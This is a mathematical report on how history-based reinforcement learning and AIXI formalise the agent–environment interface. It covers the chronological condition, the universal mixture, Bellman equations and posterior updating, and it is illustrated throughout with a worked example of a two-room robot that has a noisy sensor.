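# The agent–environment interface in history-based reinforcement learning and AIXI: what it assumes and which theorems depend on it

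## Agents, environments and histories

Reinforcement learning is the study of systems that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Its models consist of an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which returns a percept after each action. In the best-known version, the environment is a Markov decision process, where the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. History-based (or general) reinforcement learning drops this restriction, so the next percept may depend on the whole history of actions and percepts. From 2000 onwards, Marcus Hutter developed a theory of history-based reinforcement learning around AIXI, an idealised agent that has unlimited computing power and knows almost nothing about its environment in advance.

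In both versions, the agent's rule for choosing actions lies outside the environment, and the two interact only through actions and percepts. Many theorems depend on this assumption, which is true for a chess program but is an idealisation for a machine that is part of the world it acts on.

### The cycle of action and percept

At time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. Then step t+1 begins. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and the data packets it sends over a network, and whose observations are camera and sensor readings. The reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

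A history is the record of all this in order. At the start of step t it reads

hₜ = a₁e₁a₂e₂ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁

and h₁ is empty. A policy π is a function that takes a history and gives a probability for each possible next action, π(aₜ | hₜ). An environment ν is a function that takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each possible next percept, ν(eₜ | hₜaₜ); actions still to come have no place in it. The letter μ stands for the true environment. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) uses a single definition for the true environment and for the agent's model of it. This is convenient, since one can then compare belief and world percept by percept.

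A policy is defined for every history, including those that never occur. In this theory the agent is just its policy, and Leike usually makes no distinction between the two. The agent has no body or running time unless the model explicitly includes them.

Everything else, including other agents, belongs to the environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* how to turn a multiplayer game into an ordinary single-agent environment, by fixing the policies of all but one player and averaging over whatever that player does not see. Even the agent's own camera can be part of the environment, as it is in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), where the designer chooses it.

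A policy and an environment together give every finite history a probability, the history distribution:

ν^π(a₁e₁ … aₜeₜ) = ∏ₖ₌₁ᵗ π(aₖ | hₖ) · ν(eₖ | hₖaₖ)

The agent aims to find a policy with high expected reward under this distribution, usually with later rewards given less weight. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) still uses this pair of functions, but it defines reward as a separate function of history and action instead of including it in the percept.

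### From bandits to histories

The familiar settings of reinforcement learning are restrictions on what the next percept may depend on. The tightest is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from the slot machine. It has no observations, only rewards, and in Leike's formula the history drops out:

ν(eₜ | hₜaₜ) = ν(eₜ | aₜ)

Each arm gives rewards from its own fixed distribution. The agent still has to choose between the arm with the best average reward so far and the arm it knows least about, so it already faces the conflict between exploiting and exploring.

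In a Markov decision process (MDP) the previous observation matters as well, and nothing before it does:

ν(eₜ | hₜaₜ) = ν(eₜ | oₜ₋₁aₜ)

Observations in an MDP are therefore called states, and a bandit is an MDP with one state. Most Atari 2600 games become MDPs when four successive frames are treated as one percept.

For example, a robot starts in room A of a flat with two rooms, A and B. It can stay, which always works, or move to the other room, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. A sensor reports the room, and a module gives a reward of 1 when the reading is B and 0 when it is A. With a perfect sensor, this is an MDP, and a table with four rows, one for each combination of room and action, describes it completely. From A, "move" gives the reading B with probability 0.9, whatever the robot did before.

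Now suppose the sensor errs one time in five. If the robot first stays and the sensor reads B, the reading is wrong, because staying never fails. If the robot stays again, the chance of another B is 0.20. If the robot instead moves first and the sensor reads B, it is in B with probability 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, and if it then stays, the chance of another B is about 0.78. The last reading and the next action are the same in both cases, but the predictions differ, so the readings are no longer states. The reward adds no information, because it only repeats the reading.

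A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles this by putting the states out of sight. It has a set of hidden states with a starting state s₀, a function ν′ that gives the next state from the current state and the action, and a function ν″ that gives the percept from the state. The probability of a run of percepts, given the actions fed in, is

ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) = Σ ∏ₖ₌₁ᵗ ν′(sₖ | sₖ₋₁, aₖ) · ν″(eₖ | sₖ)

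where the sum runs over all sequences of hidden states s₁ … sₜ. Leike's printed definition has the product without the sum, which covers one particular sequence; a probability for the percepts alone has to add up all of them. For the robot, feed in "move, stay" and ask for the readings B, B. If the move succeeded, the contribution is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. If it failed and the sensor erred twice, the contribution is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004. The total is 0.58.

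Larger examples work the same way. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tests agents on a grid of tiles where the agent observes only which of its four neighbouring tiles are walls. Some tiles that look exactly like empty ones occasionally give a reward of 100.

The robot's world can also be described without rooms. As a history-based environment, it is an infinite table that gives the probability of each reading for every history and action, such as 0.20 for B after "stay, B, stay" and 0.78 for B after "move, B, stay". The table makes the same predictions as the POMDP. But such a table can also describe worlds that no finite set of states can. For example, a function of the history can describe a door that jams whenever the number of attempted moves is a perfect square. No finite set of states is enough for this, because the count grows without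 limit and the squares never form a repeating pattern.

Every history-based environment is a POMDP if the set of states may be infinite. The thesis *AIXIjs* (2017) describes the general method of adding to the state whatever part of the past the next percept depends on, until the Markov property holds. In the extreme case, the state is the entire history. The POMDP then starts in the empty history, moves from state h under action a to state hae with probability ν(e | ha), and emits that state's last percept e with certainty. Only one sequence of states is compatible with any given actions and percepts, so the sum over state sequences reduces to a single product, which equals the probability of those percepts in the original environment. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) takes complete histories as the state space.

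The translation is exact, but little of the MDP theory carries over. Learning algorithms for MDPs typically rely on visiting each state many times. Here each state is a history, and no history occurs twice in one run.

This generality is useful for modelling an environment that contains a second learner. As Leike points out, learners are not Markov, because a learner's next action depends on its whole past. An MDP therefore describes a world simpler than the agent in it, and including a second learner requires histories or hidden states.

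### Acting in an unknown environment

The agent does not know μ. A Bayesian agent starts with a class of candidate environments and gives each a positive weight, its prior probability. The mixture ξ is the weighted average of their predictions. After each percept e, the agent multiplies the weight of every candidate ν by ν(e)/ξ(e), where ν(e) and ξ(e) are the probabilities that ν and the mixture gave to e. A candidate therefore gains weight when it gave e a higher probability than the mixture did.

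Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, each with weight ½: its sensor works and is right 80% of the time, or its sensor is broken and reads A or B at random. The robot stays in A and reads A. This reading had probability 0.8 under the first hypothesis, 0.5 under the second and 0.65 under the mixture, so the weight of the working sensor rises to about 0.62. After ten such steps, with eight readings of A and two of B, the weight is 0.87.

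All this assumes that the mixture gives positive weight to the process that generates the data. Such a mixture is said to have a grain of truth, a phrase that Meulemans and colleagues trace to the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer. If the sensor is in fact right 70% of the time, the robot's two-item list has no grain of truth, and more data will not add the missing item. With a grain of truth, a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one, even if the environment is neither Markov nor stationary. The guarantee applies only to histories that the agent's own policy produces, so it does not cover what would have followed from actions the agent never takes.

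AIXI applies this to a very large class, which contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, with estimates that only ever rise towards the right value. Simpler environments get more weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains the idea using programs that turn actions into percepts. A program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ) and drops out once its output contradicts the history. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs, assuming it will keep choosing this way. Hutter's 2003 recipe takes the equations for optimal action in a known environment μ and replaces μ with ξ.

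No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter reports that an approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a small version of poker just by playing them. Leike says that neural networks easily outperform such approximations, and recommends treating AIXI as a description of an ideal rather than a plan for building an agent. That seems right, so the theorems matter more in this report than how well the approximations play.

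AIXI's environment class is large, but it contains only environments that can be approximated from below. AIXI itself cannot be approximated this way, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is outside the class. This violates the grain-of-truth assumption, which requires the class to contain the true environment.

### The dualistic model

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this arrangement dualistic. The agent is distinct from the environment and influences it only through actions, and the environment has no other information about the agent. Meulemans and colleagues call it "decoupled". In Hutter's 2003 construction, the agent and environment are two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write on tapes) connected by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has its own work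 tape, which the other cannot access.

In the robot example, suppose one policy moves at the start and after a reading of A, and stays after a reading of B. It produces the history "move, B, stay, B" with probability 0.58. A second policy, which tosses a fair coin to choose each action, produces the same history with probability ½ × ½ × 0.58 = 0.145. The environment contributes a factor of 0.58 in both cases, while the first policy contributes a factor of 1 and the second a factor of ¼.

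This could fail in two ways. A caretaker who has read the robot's program might lock the door against robots programmed to settle in B, and then the factor 0.58 would depend on the policy even where the actions are identical. Or damp in room B might corrupt the robot's memory, so that its later actions would no longer come from π. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, are concerned with the second case when they describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is computing the player.

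Everitt and colleagues regard the dualistic model as accurate for programs that play chess, Go or video games, and they think this explains why it is used throughout AI research. Real machines are part of the world that computes them, and for those they recommend a physicalistic model, in which the environment contains information about the agent that the agent itself lacks. Decision theory for physicalistic models is much less developed. The dualistic model has the advantage that one can hold the environment ν fixed, change the policy, and compare the rewards each policy would earn.

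## The environment as a measure over percepts given actions

Comparing policies in a fixed environment requires a description of the environment that contains no policy. The one-step probabilities ν(eₜ | hₜaₜ) are one such description. In another, the environment takes a whole string of actions and gives a probability for a whole string of percepts:

ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ)

or ν(e‖a) for short. For the robot with the faulty sensor, ν(B, B ‖ move, stay) = 0.58. The percepts before the double bar are what comes out, and the actions after it are what goes in. The actions themselves have no probability under ν.

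### The chronological condition

Not every function of this form describes a world in which actions and percepts take turns, because percepts must not depend on actions that come later. Leike expresses this with infinite action sequences: if two of them agree on the first t actions, the first t percepts must have the same probability under both. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, work with finite strings and require that

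Σ ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) = ν(e₁ … eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all values of the last percept eₜ, and ν equals 1 for empty strings. The left side is the probability of the earlier percepts when all t actions go in. Since aₜ does not appear on the right, the last action cannot change that probability. This is the chronological condition.

It holds exactly when ν(e‖a) is a product of one-step probabilities:

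ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) = ∏ₖ₌₁ᵗ ν(eₖ | hₖaₖ)

One half of the proof starts from the product. Only the last factor contains eₜ or aₜ, and that factor sums to 1 over eₜ. Summing the product over eₜ therefore leaves the product for t−1 steps, as the condition requires.

For the other half, suppose that ν(e‖a) satisfies the condition, and define the one-step probabilities as ratios:

ν(eₜ | hₜaₜ) = ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) / ν(e₁ … eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

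These ratios are never negative, and by the condition they sum to 1 over eₜ, so they form a probability distribution for every history and action. Their product is ν(e‖a), because each numerator cancels the next denominator. If a denominator is zero, the percepts so far have probability zero, and we can choose any distribution for the next percept, since the condition makes the numerator zero too.

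### Why it is not a conditional probability

The notation resembles P(e | a), and Hutter called these functions "chronological conditional semimeasures". Leike finds the name confusing and writes "contextual" instead of "conditional". In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) keep the old name but warn that no conditional probabilities are involved. A conditional probability P(e | a) is P(a, e) divided by P(a), and ν does not define P(a).

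For each fixed string of actions, the probabilities ν(e‖a) of all percept strings of the same length sum to 1. Summing over all action strings as well therefore gives the number of action strings. With two actions, this is 4 after two steps and 1,024 after ten, so ν(e‖a) is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, which would always sum to 1.

Once the robot has a policy, conditional probabilities exist, but they differ from the values of ν. Under the earlier policy, which stays after a reading of B and otherwise moves, the actions "move, stay" imply that the first reading was B. Given those actions, that reading therefore has conditional probability 1, while ν(B ‖ move) is 0.74. The second action did not affect the first reading, but it is evidence about it. For the same reason, the conditional probability of the readings B, B given "move, stay" is 0.58/0.74, or about 0.78, while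 ν(B, B ‖ move, stay) is 0.58.

### A percept that copies a later action

A two-step environment in which all actions and percepts are 0 or 1 can violate the chronological condition. Suppose the first percept equals the second action, and the second percept is always 0. Any fixed string of actions then gives a valid probability distribution over percepts. For example, the actions 0, 1 produce the percepts 1, 0 with certainty. But summing over the second percept gives e₁ = 1 a probability of 1 if a₂ = 1 and 0 if a₂ = 0, so the probability of the first percept depends on a later action, which the condition forbids.

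Suppose the first action is always 0 and a policy chooses the second action after seeing the first percept. The policy "do the opposite of percept 1" sets a₂ = 1 − e₁, but the environment requires e₁ = a₂, so no history satisfies both. The policy "copy percept 1" has two consistent histories, e₁ = a₂ = 0 and e₁ = a₂ = 1, and nothing determines which one occurs. Multiplying the policy's probabilities by ν(e‖a) and summing over all histories gives 0 for the first policy and 2 for the second. A policy that tosses a coin for a₂ gives the correct total of 1, so the defect appears only when actions respond to percepts.

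Physicists who study processes without a fixed time order encounter both undetermined and contradictory interactions. *The space of logically consistent classical processes without causal order* (Baumeler and Wolf, 2015) describes a party that exchanges bits with an environment, where the bit it receives is the one it sends. If the party forwards the bit unchanged, its value is undetermined. If the party negates it, the result is the grandfather paradox. The paper accepts an environment as logically consistent only if the total probability is 1 whatever the party does. *What makes a causal loop consistent?* (Dourdent, Leitherer and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement for deterministic processes as exactly one consistent outcome for every choice of behaviour.

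Adding a rule to the environment for choosing between the copying policy's two histories would not resolve the contrary policy's failure. *Equivalence of Grandfather and Information Antinomy Under Intervention* (2020) shows that the two failures are equivalent when agents' behavior is unrestricted.

For a single agent, the chronological condition is necessary. Suppose the total over histories of length t is 1 for every policy. Changing a deterministic policy's last action after just one particular history of the first t−1 steps can affect only the terms that continue that history, so their sum must stay the same. The sum over eₜ therefore does not depend on aₜ, which is the chronological condition. The same argument then applies to t−1, and so on down to the first step.

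Assuming a fixed order of events loses no generality in a theory of one agent, but with three agents it excludes some consistent worlds. In the Lugano process, which Dourdent and colleagues use as an example, three isolated parties each receive a bit and then send one. The first receives 1 exactly when the third sends 1 and the second sends 0. The second receives 1 exactly when the first sends 1 and the third sends 0, and the third receives 1 exactly when the second sends 1 and the first sends 0. No party can come first, because the bit each one receives depends on what the other two send. Yet whatever rule each party uses to choose its bit from the one it receives, there is exactly one consistent outcome. If all three forward their bits, for example, all the bits are 0. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) describes an earlier case of this kind, found by the control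 theorist Hans Witsenhausen.

### One history distribution for each policy

With the chronological condition in place, the environment's factors in the history distribution combine into ν(e‖a):

ν^π(a₁e₁ … aₜeₜ) = ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) · ∏ₖ₌₁ᵗ π(aₖ | hₖ)

Summing over the last percept removes the environment's last factor, and then summing over the last action removes the policy's. This leaves the probability of the history one step shorter. The probabilities of all histories of a given length therefore sum to 1, and the distributions for different lengths are consistent with each other.

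This determines the probability of every finite history, but the theory also needs probabilities for events such as "the sensor reads B infinitely often". By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, a sequence of one-step distributions, each of which may depend on everything before it, determines exactly one probability measure over infinite sequences. Each pair of policy and environment therefore has exactly one history distribution. Tatikonda and Mitter use the theorem in the same way in *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback*, for a communication channel whose sender can see what has arrived.

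As an example, take the history "move, A, move, B" under the robot's policy from above. After the first move, there are two ways to read A. The robot may be in B with a wrong reading (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), or still in A with a correct one (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). A second move gives the reading B with probability 0.26 if the robot was in B and 0.74 if it was in A. The environment's factor is 0.18 × 0.26 + 0.08 × 0.74 = 0.106. The policy takes both actions with certainty, so this is also the probability of the history. The policy can produce four histories of length two:

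| History | Probability |
|---|---|
| move, B, stay, B | 0.580 |
| move, B, stay, A | 0.160 |
| move, A, move, A | 0.154 |
| move, A, move, B | 0.106 |

ν(e‖a) sums to 1 over the four strings consistent with the policy, and to 4 over all sixteen strings of two actions and two readings.

### The universal mixture

Hutter's mixture ξ, which AIXI uses as its belief, has the same form as an environment. It is a weighted sum

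ξ(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) = Σ w_ν · ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ)

over all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures ν, meaning those that some program can approximate from below. In a semimeasure, the sum in the chronological condition may fall short of the right-hand side. Veness and colleagues set the weight w_ν to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of its shortest description. Wyeth and Hutter allow any positive weights that sum to at most 1 and are themselves lower semicomputable, such as 1/(i(i+1)) for the i-th environment in a list.

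The other form of the mixture uses programs. Take a universal machine U, one that can run any program, and give it a separate tape for the actions. The machine may read only the first t actions before it writes percept t. Then, up to a constant factor,

ξ(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all programs p that answer the actions a₁ … aₜ with the percepts e₁ … eₜ, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. These programs toss no coins, but they can still represent a random world. Hutter shows that a probability distribution over deterministic environments defines an ordinary ν(e‖a): one adds up the probabilities of all the deterministic environments that give the percepts e for the actions a. In the robot's case, a deterministic environment would fix in advance which moves fail and which readings are wrong. The number 0.58 is then the total probability of the fixed plans that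 answer "move, stay" with B, B.

Veness and colleagues prove in one line that a mixture of environments satisfies the chronological condition, by moving the sum over the last percept inside the weighted sum. A planning method for known environments therefore also works with a mixture. However, Wyeth and Hutter report that a mixture-like alternative from Hutter's 2005 book is not chronological. This alternative can be read as an attempt to update on intended actions in advance.

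The ratios that update the mixture's weights contain no probability of the actions, so choosing an action moves no weight until its percept arrives.

Veness and colleagues also show that, for every sequence of actions, the expected squared differences between the predictions of the mixture ξ and those of the true environment μ sum to at most −ln w_μ, provided μ is in the class. For the robot that gives weight ½ to a working sensor, the bound is ln 2, or about 0.69, over its whole life. For the universal mixture, it is K(μ) ln 2. The chronological condition allows the proof to replace the probability of the first k percepts with a sum over all their continuations up to step n, even though the continuations involve later actions. The bound also holds when a policy chooses the actions, because the policy's factors cancel in the ratio of μ^π to ξ^π. The bound applies only to predictions, and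 good predictions for the actions taken do not guarantee high reward.

### Joint distributions and causal conditioning

A joint distribution over actions and percepts also defines an environment. Wyeth and Hutter multiply together the probabilities of each percept given everything before it, leaving out the probabilities of the actions. The result is chronological. Conversely, every chronological ν comes from some joint distribution, such as the one that chooses each action uniformly at random and draws the percepts from ν. For the robot, choosing actions this way is the coin-tossing policy, and removing its factor of ¼ from the joint probability of "move, B, stay, B" gives 0.58 again.

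This correspondence seems to break down for lower semicomputable semimeasures. Converting the environment to the joint distribution causes no difficulty, since it only multiplies rising estimates of ν(e‖a) by a fixed number. Converting back requires division, because the probability of a percept is the joint probability of the history with that percept divided by the joint probability of the history without it. Estimates of both rise, but their quotient can fall. If the numerator's estimate goes from 0.1 to 0.2 while the denominator's goes from 0.1 to 0.4, the quotient falls from 1 to 0.5, so it is not an approximation from below. Wyeth and Hutter know that such quotients need not be lower semicomputable, but they have no clean example in which the whole environment fails to be. They think these difficulties justify Hutter's decision to build a separate mixture for environments, even though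 a universal mixture for ordinary sequences already existed.

The double bar is also standard notation in information theory for causal conditioning, which Gerhard Kramer introduced. *Capacity Region of the Finite-State Multiple Access Channel with and without Feedback* (2007) defines causal conditioning as a product of one-step probabilities in which each output depends on earlier outputs and on the inputs up to a chosen delay. An environment is the case of percepts conditioned on actions with no delay, and a policy is the case of actions conditioned on percepts with a delay of one step. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009) explains that James Massey had already split a joint distribution into two such factors. His split has the same form as the history distribution ν^π.

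Massey's directed information measures how much information inputs give about outputs, without counting information that flows from outputs back to inputs. Suppose the percepts are fair coin tosses that no action affects, and the agent's second action copies the first percept. After two steps, actions and percepts share one bit of mutual information, but the directed information from actions to percepts is zero because the whole bit flows from percept to action. Tatikonda and Mitter quote Massey's explanation that "statistical dependence, unlike causality, has no inherent directivity." *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) applies a generalised version of directed information to agents, defining empowerment as the influence of an agent's actions on its observations and plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions. An agent's plasticity then equals its environment's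 empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity.

Information theorists also hold one factor fixed and vary the other. *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback* (2013), for example, fixes the channel and optimises over the sender's factor. But if causal conditioning starts from a joint distribution, it has no definite value after histories of probability zero. Hutter instead starts with the environment and defines it for every history, including those that follow actions the agent never takes.

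### What the interface assumes

The formula for ν^π combines several assumptions, which can fail separately.

- Actions and percepts strictly alternate, so the world does not move on while the agent is still computing. Leike admits that discrete steps look unnatural for a robot in a continuous world, but points out that its electronics run at discrete frequencies anyway.

- The sets of possible actions and percepts are fixed from the start. Hutter and Leike both take them to be finite. A robot that will later receive an arm needs the arm's commands in its action set from the first step, where they do nothing until the arm arrives. AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of these sets, though Hutter expects no bias if they are simple enough, such as all strings of length 2¹⁶.

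- Actions arrive unaltered. The same aₜ appears in the policy's factor, in the environment's factor and in the history. A slipping wheel does not violate this, because the command still arrives and the slip belongs to ν. A faulty controller that replaces "stay" with "move" and records "move" does violate it, since the recorded action no longer comes from π.

- Percepts are the only influence on the agent. The environment cannot rewrite the agent's memory or its program, or switch it off, except in the sense that a model may include some percept that stands for being off. Damp that corrupts the robot's memory breaks this assumption even if the sensor and motors work perfectly.

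- The environment responds to actions and not to the policy behind them. This is policy independence, and it is visible in the notation: ν(eₜ | hₜaₜ) has no place for π. It has a consequence that one can test. After "move, B, stay", the chance of another B must be 0.78 both for the robot that always stays after B and for the one that tossed a coin. An environment that reads the policy can still satisfy the chronological condition for each policy separately, as when the caretaker reads the robot's program and locks the door before the robot starts. Every policy then has its own history distribution and no paradox arises, but there is no longer a single ν in which to compare them.

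## Value functions and Bellman equations

To rank policies in a fixed environment, the theory needs one number for each policy. That number is the policy's value, the average reward it collects from a given history onwards. Leike defines the value of policy π in environment ν after history hₜ as

V_ν^π(hₜ) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | hₜ]

Here E is the expectation under the history distribution ν^π, γₖ is the weight of the reward at step k, and Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onwards, which must be finite. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values do too. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter leaves out the weights and adds up the rewards up to a last step m. Most of the robot examples below do the same, with m = 2.

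A policy also needs a value after histories that it never produces. If the robot's policy is to stay in room A for ever, the history "move, B" has probability zero, and one cannot condition on it in the usual way. But one can use only the factors from step t onwards:

ν^π(aₜeₜ … aₘeₘ | hₜ) = ∏ₖ₌ₜᵐ π(aₖ | hₖ) · ν(eₖ | hₖaₖ)

When hₜ has positive probability, this product is the ordinary conditional probability, because the earlier factors cancel. The product is also defined when hₜ has probability zero, because π and ν are defined at every history.

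### The Bellman equation

The Bellman equation expresses the value now through the values one step later. Suppose first that rewards stop after step m. By definition,

Γₜ · V_ν^π(hₜ) = Σ ν^π(aₜeₜ … aₘeₘ | hₜ) · (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ)

where the sum runs over all continuations of hₜ. Now insert the product form and move the two factors for step t to the front:

= Σ_a π(a | hₜ) Σ_e ν(e | hₜa) · Σ ν^π(aₜ₊₁eₜ₊₁ … aₘeₘ | hₜae) · (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ)

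The innermost sum runs over continuations of hₜae. The reward rₜ is part of e, so it is constant there, and the probabilities it multiplies sum to 1. The other rewards give Γₜ₊₁ times the value after hₜae. Dividing by Γₜ yields

V_ν^π(hₜ) = Σ_a π(a | hₜ) Σ_e ν(e | hₜa) · (γₜrₜ + Γₜ₊₁ · V_ν^π(hₜae)) / Γₜ

The equation also holds without a last step, because the weights have a finite sum.

The product form assumes policy independence, because it uses the same factor ν(e | hₜa) for every policy. This assumption hardly matters for a single policy, since the algebra would also work with probabilities specific to that policy. But when the robot changes what it will do later, the assumption ensures that only the value after hₜae changes and the coefficients for step t stay the same.

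Suppose the robot with the faulty sensor again follows the policy that stays after a reading of B and otherwise moves. Its expected further reward is 0.58/0.74, or 0.784, after "move, B" and 0.106/0.26, or 0.408, after "move, A". The Bellman equation then gives an expected total reward over the two steps of 0.74 × (1 + 0.784) + 0.26 × 0.408 = 1.426. Adding up the rewards of the policy's four possible histories, each weighted by its probability, gives the same total.

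### Optimal value

The optimal value V_ν^∗(hₜ) is the highest value that any policy reaches after hₜ. It obeys a similar equation, with a maximum in place of the policy's average over actions:

V_ν^∗(hₜ) = max_a Σ_e ν(e | hₜa) · (γₜrₜ + Γₜ₊₁ · V_ν^∗(hₜae)) / Γₜ

No policy's value can exceed the right-hand side, because an average over actions is at most the maximum, and no policy's later value exceeds the optimal one. A policy reaches this bound by taking a best action a and then, after each percept e, following a policy that is optimal from hₜae. These continuations can be combined into one policy because different percepts lead to different histories. The combined policy usually differs from every policy that supplied a part of it, and it keeps their values only because ν responds to actions and not to the policy as a whole. If the environment also depends on the policy itself, those values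 can change and the recursion can fail.

Unfolding the equation over two steps, with all weights equal to 1 and no division, gives

max_a₁ Σ_e₁ max_a₂ Σ_e₂ (r₁ + r₂) · ν(e₁, e₂ ‖ a₁, a₂)

Collecting both rewards at the end requires the chronological condition that the probability of e₁ does not depend on a₂. Leike's printed version multiplies each reward only by the factors up to its own step, so it counts early rewards once for every possible later percept. Hutter's version multiplies the rewards by the full product.

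The table lists the ingredients for the robot. The last two columns give the probability of the first reading and a second reading of B together.

| First action and reading | Probability of the reading | Then "stay" and read B | Then "move" and read B |
|---|---|---|---|
| move, B | 0.74 | 0.580 | 0.202 |
| move, A | 0.26 | 0.160 | 0.106 |
| stay, B | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.148 |
| stay, A | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.592 |

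The calculation works backwards from the last step, where the second maximum is the larger of the last two numbers in each row. If the robot moves first, it should then stay whatever the sensor reads, and the total is 0.74 + 0.580 + 0.160 = 1.48. If it stays first, it should then move whatever the sensor reads, and the total is 0.20 + 0.148 + 0.592 = 0.94. The optimal value is therefore 1.48, and the best policy is to move once and then stay. After a move, a reading of A is more likely to come from a sensor error than from a failed move (0.18 against 0.08), so moving again would probably take the robot out of B.

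Maxima and sums must alternate in the order in which actions and percepts occur. With a perfect sensor, a robot that chooses both actions in advance gets at most 1.8, with "move, stay". A robot that waits for the first reading, and tries again if the move failed, gets 1.89.

Hutter considers the explicit formula more natural than a recursive one because no history recurs. The explicit formula also takes a lot of computation. With two possible actions and two possible readings at each step, its sum has 16 terms for two steps and more than a million for ten.

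The Bellman equation also shows how separate mistakes add up. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define a policy's one-step gap as how much it would gain by taking its best action now and then carrying on as before. Under geometric discounting, where each reward has γ times the weight of the one before, the policy's total shortfall from the optimal value is at most its one-step gap plus γ times the expected shortfall one step later. This expectation is taken after the action for which the optimal policy's value exceeds the policy's own by the most. The proof subtracts the policy's Bellman equation from the optimal policy's, after the same action. Both contain the same probabilities ν(e | hₜa), so the immediate rewards cancel and only later values remain. The robot policy worth 1.426 makes no mistake at first. After "move, A" it loses 0.208 by moving again, and this happens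 with probability 0.26, which accounts for the whole difference of 0.054 from 1.48.

### The policy cancels from the posterior

An agent that does not know μ has to plan with its current weights on the candidate environments. These weights do not depend on the policy that produced the data. To see this, imagine an onlooker who knows π and treats the robot's actions as random events, just like its percepts. After a history h with actions a and percepts e, Bayes' rule gives candidate ν the weight

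w(ν | h) = w_ν · ν^π(h) / Σ_ρ w_ρ · ρ^π(h)

where ρ runs over all candidates. Each ρ^π(h) is ρ(e‖a) multiplied by the probabilities that π gave to the actions. That second factor is the same for every candidate, so it comes out of the sum and cancels:

w(ν | h) = w_ν · ν(e‖a) / ξ(e‖a)

For example, suppose the robot has a perfect sensor, but its motor may be worn. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 if the motor is sound and 0.3 if it is worn, and each possibility starts with weight ½. The robot moves and reads B. If its policy chose "move" with probability p, the posterior weight of the sound motor is

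½ · p · 0.9 / (½ · p · 0.9 + ½ · p · 0.3) = 0.75

It makes no difference whether p is 1 or 0.01.

The cancellation requires π to give the action the same probability under every candidate. If robots with worn motors tended to move less often, a move would itself be evidence that the motor is sound.

When p is 0, the onlooker's fraction becomes 0/0, but the formula without π still gives 0.75. A Bayesian agent can therefore learn from histories that another policy produced. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, lacks this advantage because it has no model of the environment and learns to predict its own future reward directly, which depends on which policy is acting. If AIQI learns from another policy's histories, it will choose the actions that would be best if that policy took over afterwards.

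### Value under a mixture

Since a mixture is itself an environment, it has a value function too. For any policy π, the mixture's history distribution ξ^π is the weighted average of the distributions ν^π. Conditioning on a history h turns the prior weights into posterior ones:

ξ^π(continuation | h) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν^π(h) · ν^π(continuation | h) / ξ^π(h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν^π(continuation | h)

Multiplying by the discounted rewards and summing over continuations gives

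V_ξ^π(h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V_ν^π(h)

Value is linear in the environment, meaning that a policy's value under the mixture is the average of its values in the candidate environments. The policy must be the same in every term of the average.

Optimal value is only convex:

V_ξ^∗(h) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V_ν^∗(h)

The proof uses a policy that is optimal for ξ. By linearity, its value under ξ is the average of its values in the candidates, and each of those is at most the optimal value for that candidate. The right-hand side is the value an agent could expect if it were about to learn which candidate is true, so the difference between the two sides is the expected value it loses by not knowing.

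Suppose the robot's sensor is perfect but its two buttons may have been swapped, so that "move" makes it stay and "stay" makes it move. Each wiring has weight ½. If the robot knew the wiring, its optimal value over two steps would be 1.89 in either case. If it doesn't, one of the best policies is to press "move" first and then "stay" whatever happens. With normal wiring this policy has value 1.8, since a successful first move brings the robot to B for both readings. With swapped wiring it has value 0.9, since only the second press can move the robot. The value under the mixture is the average, 1.35, which is 0.54 less than if the robot knew the wiring.

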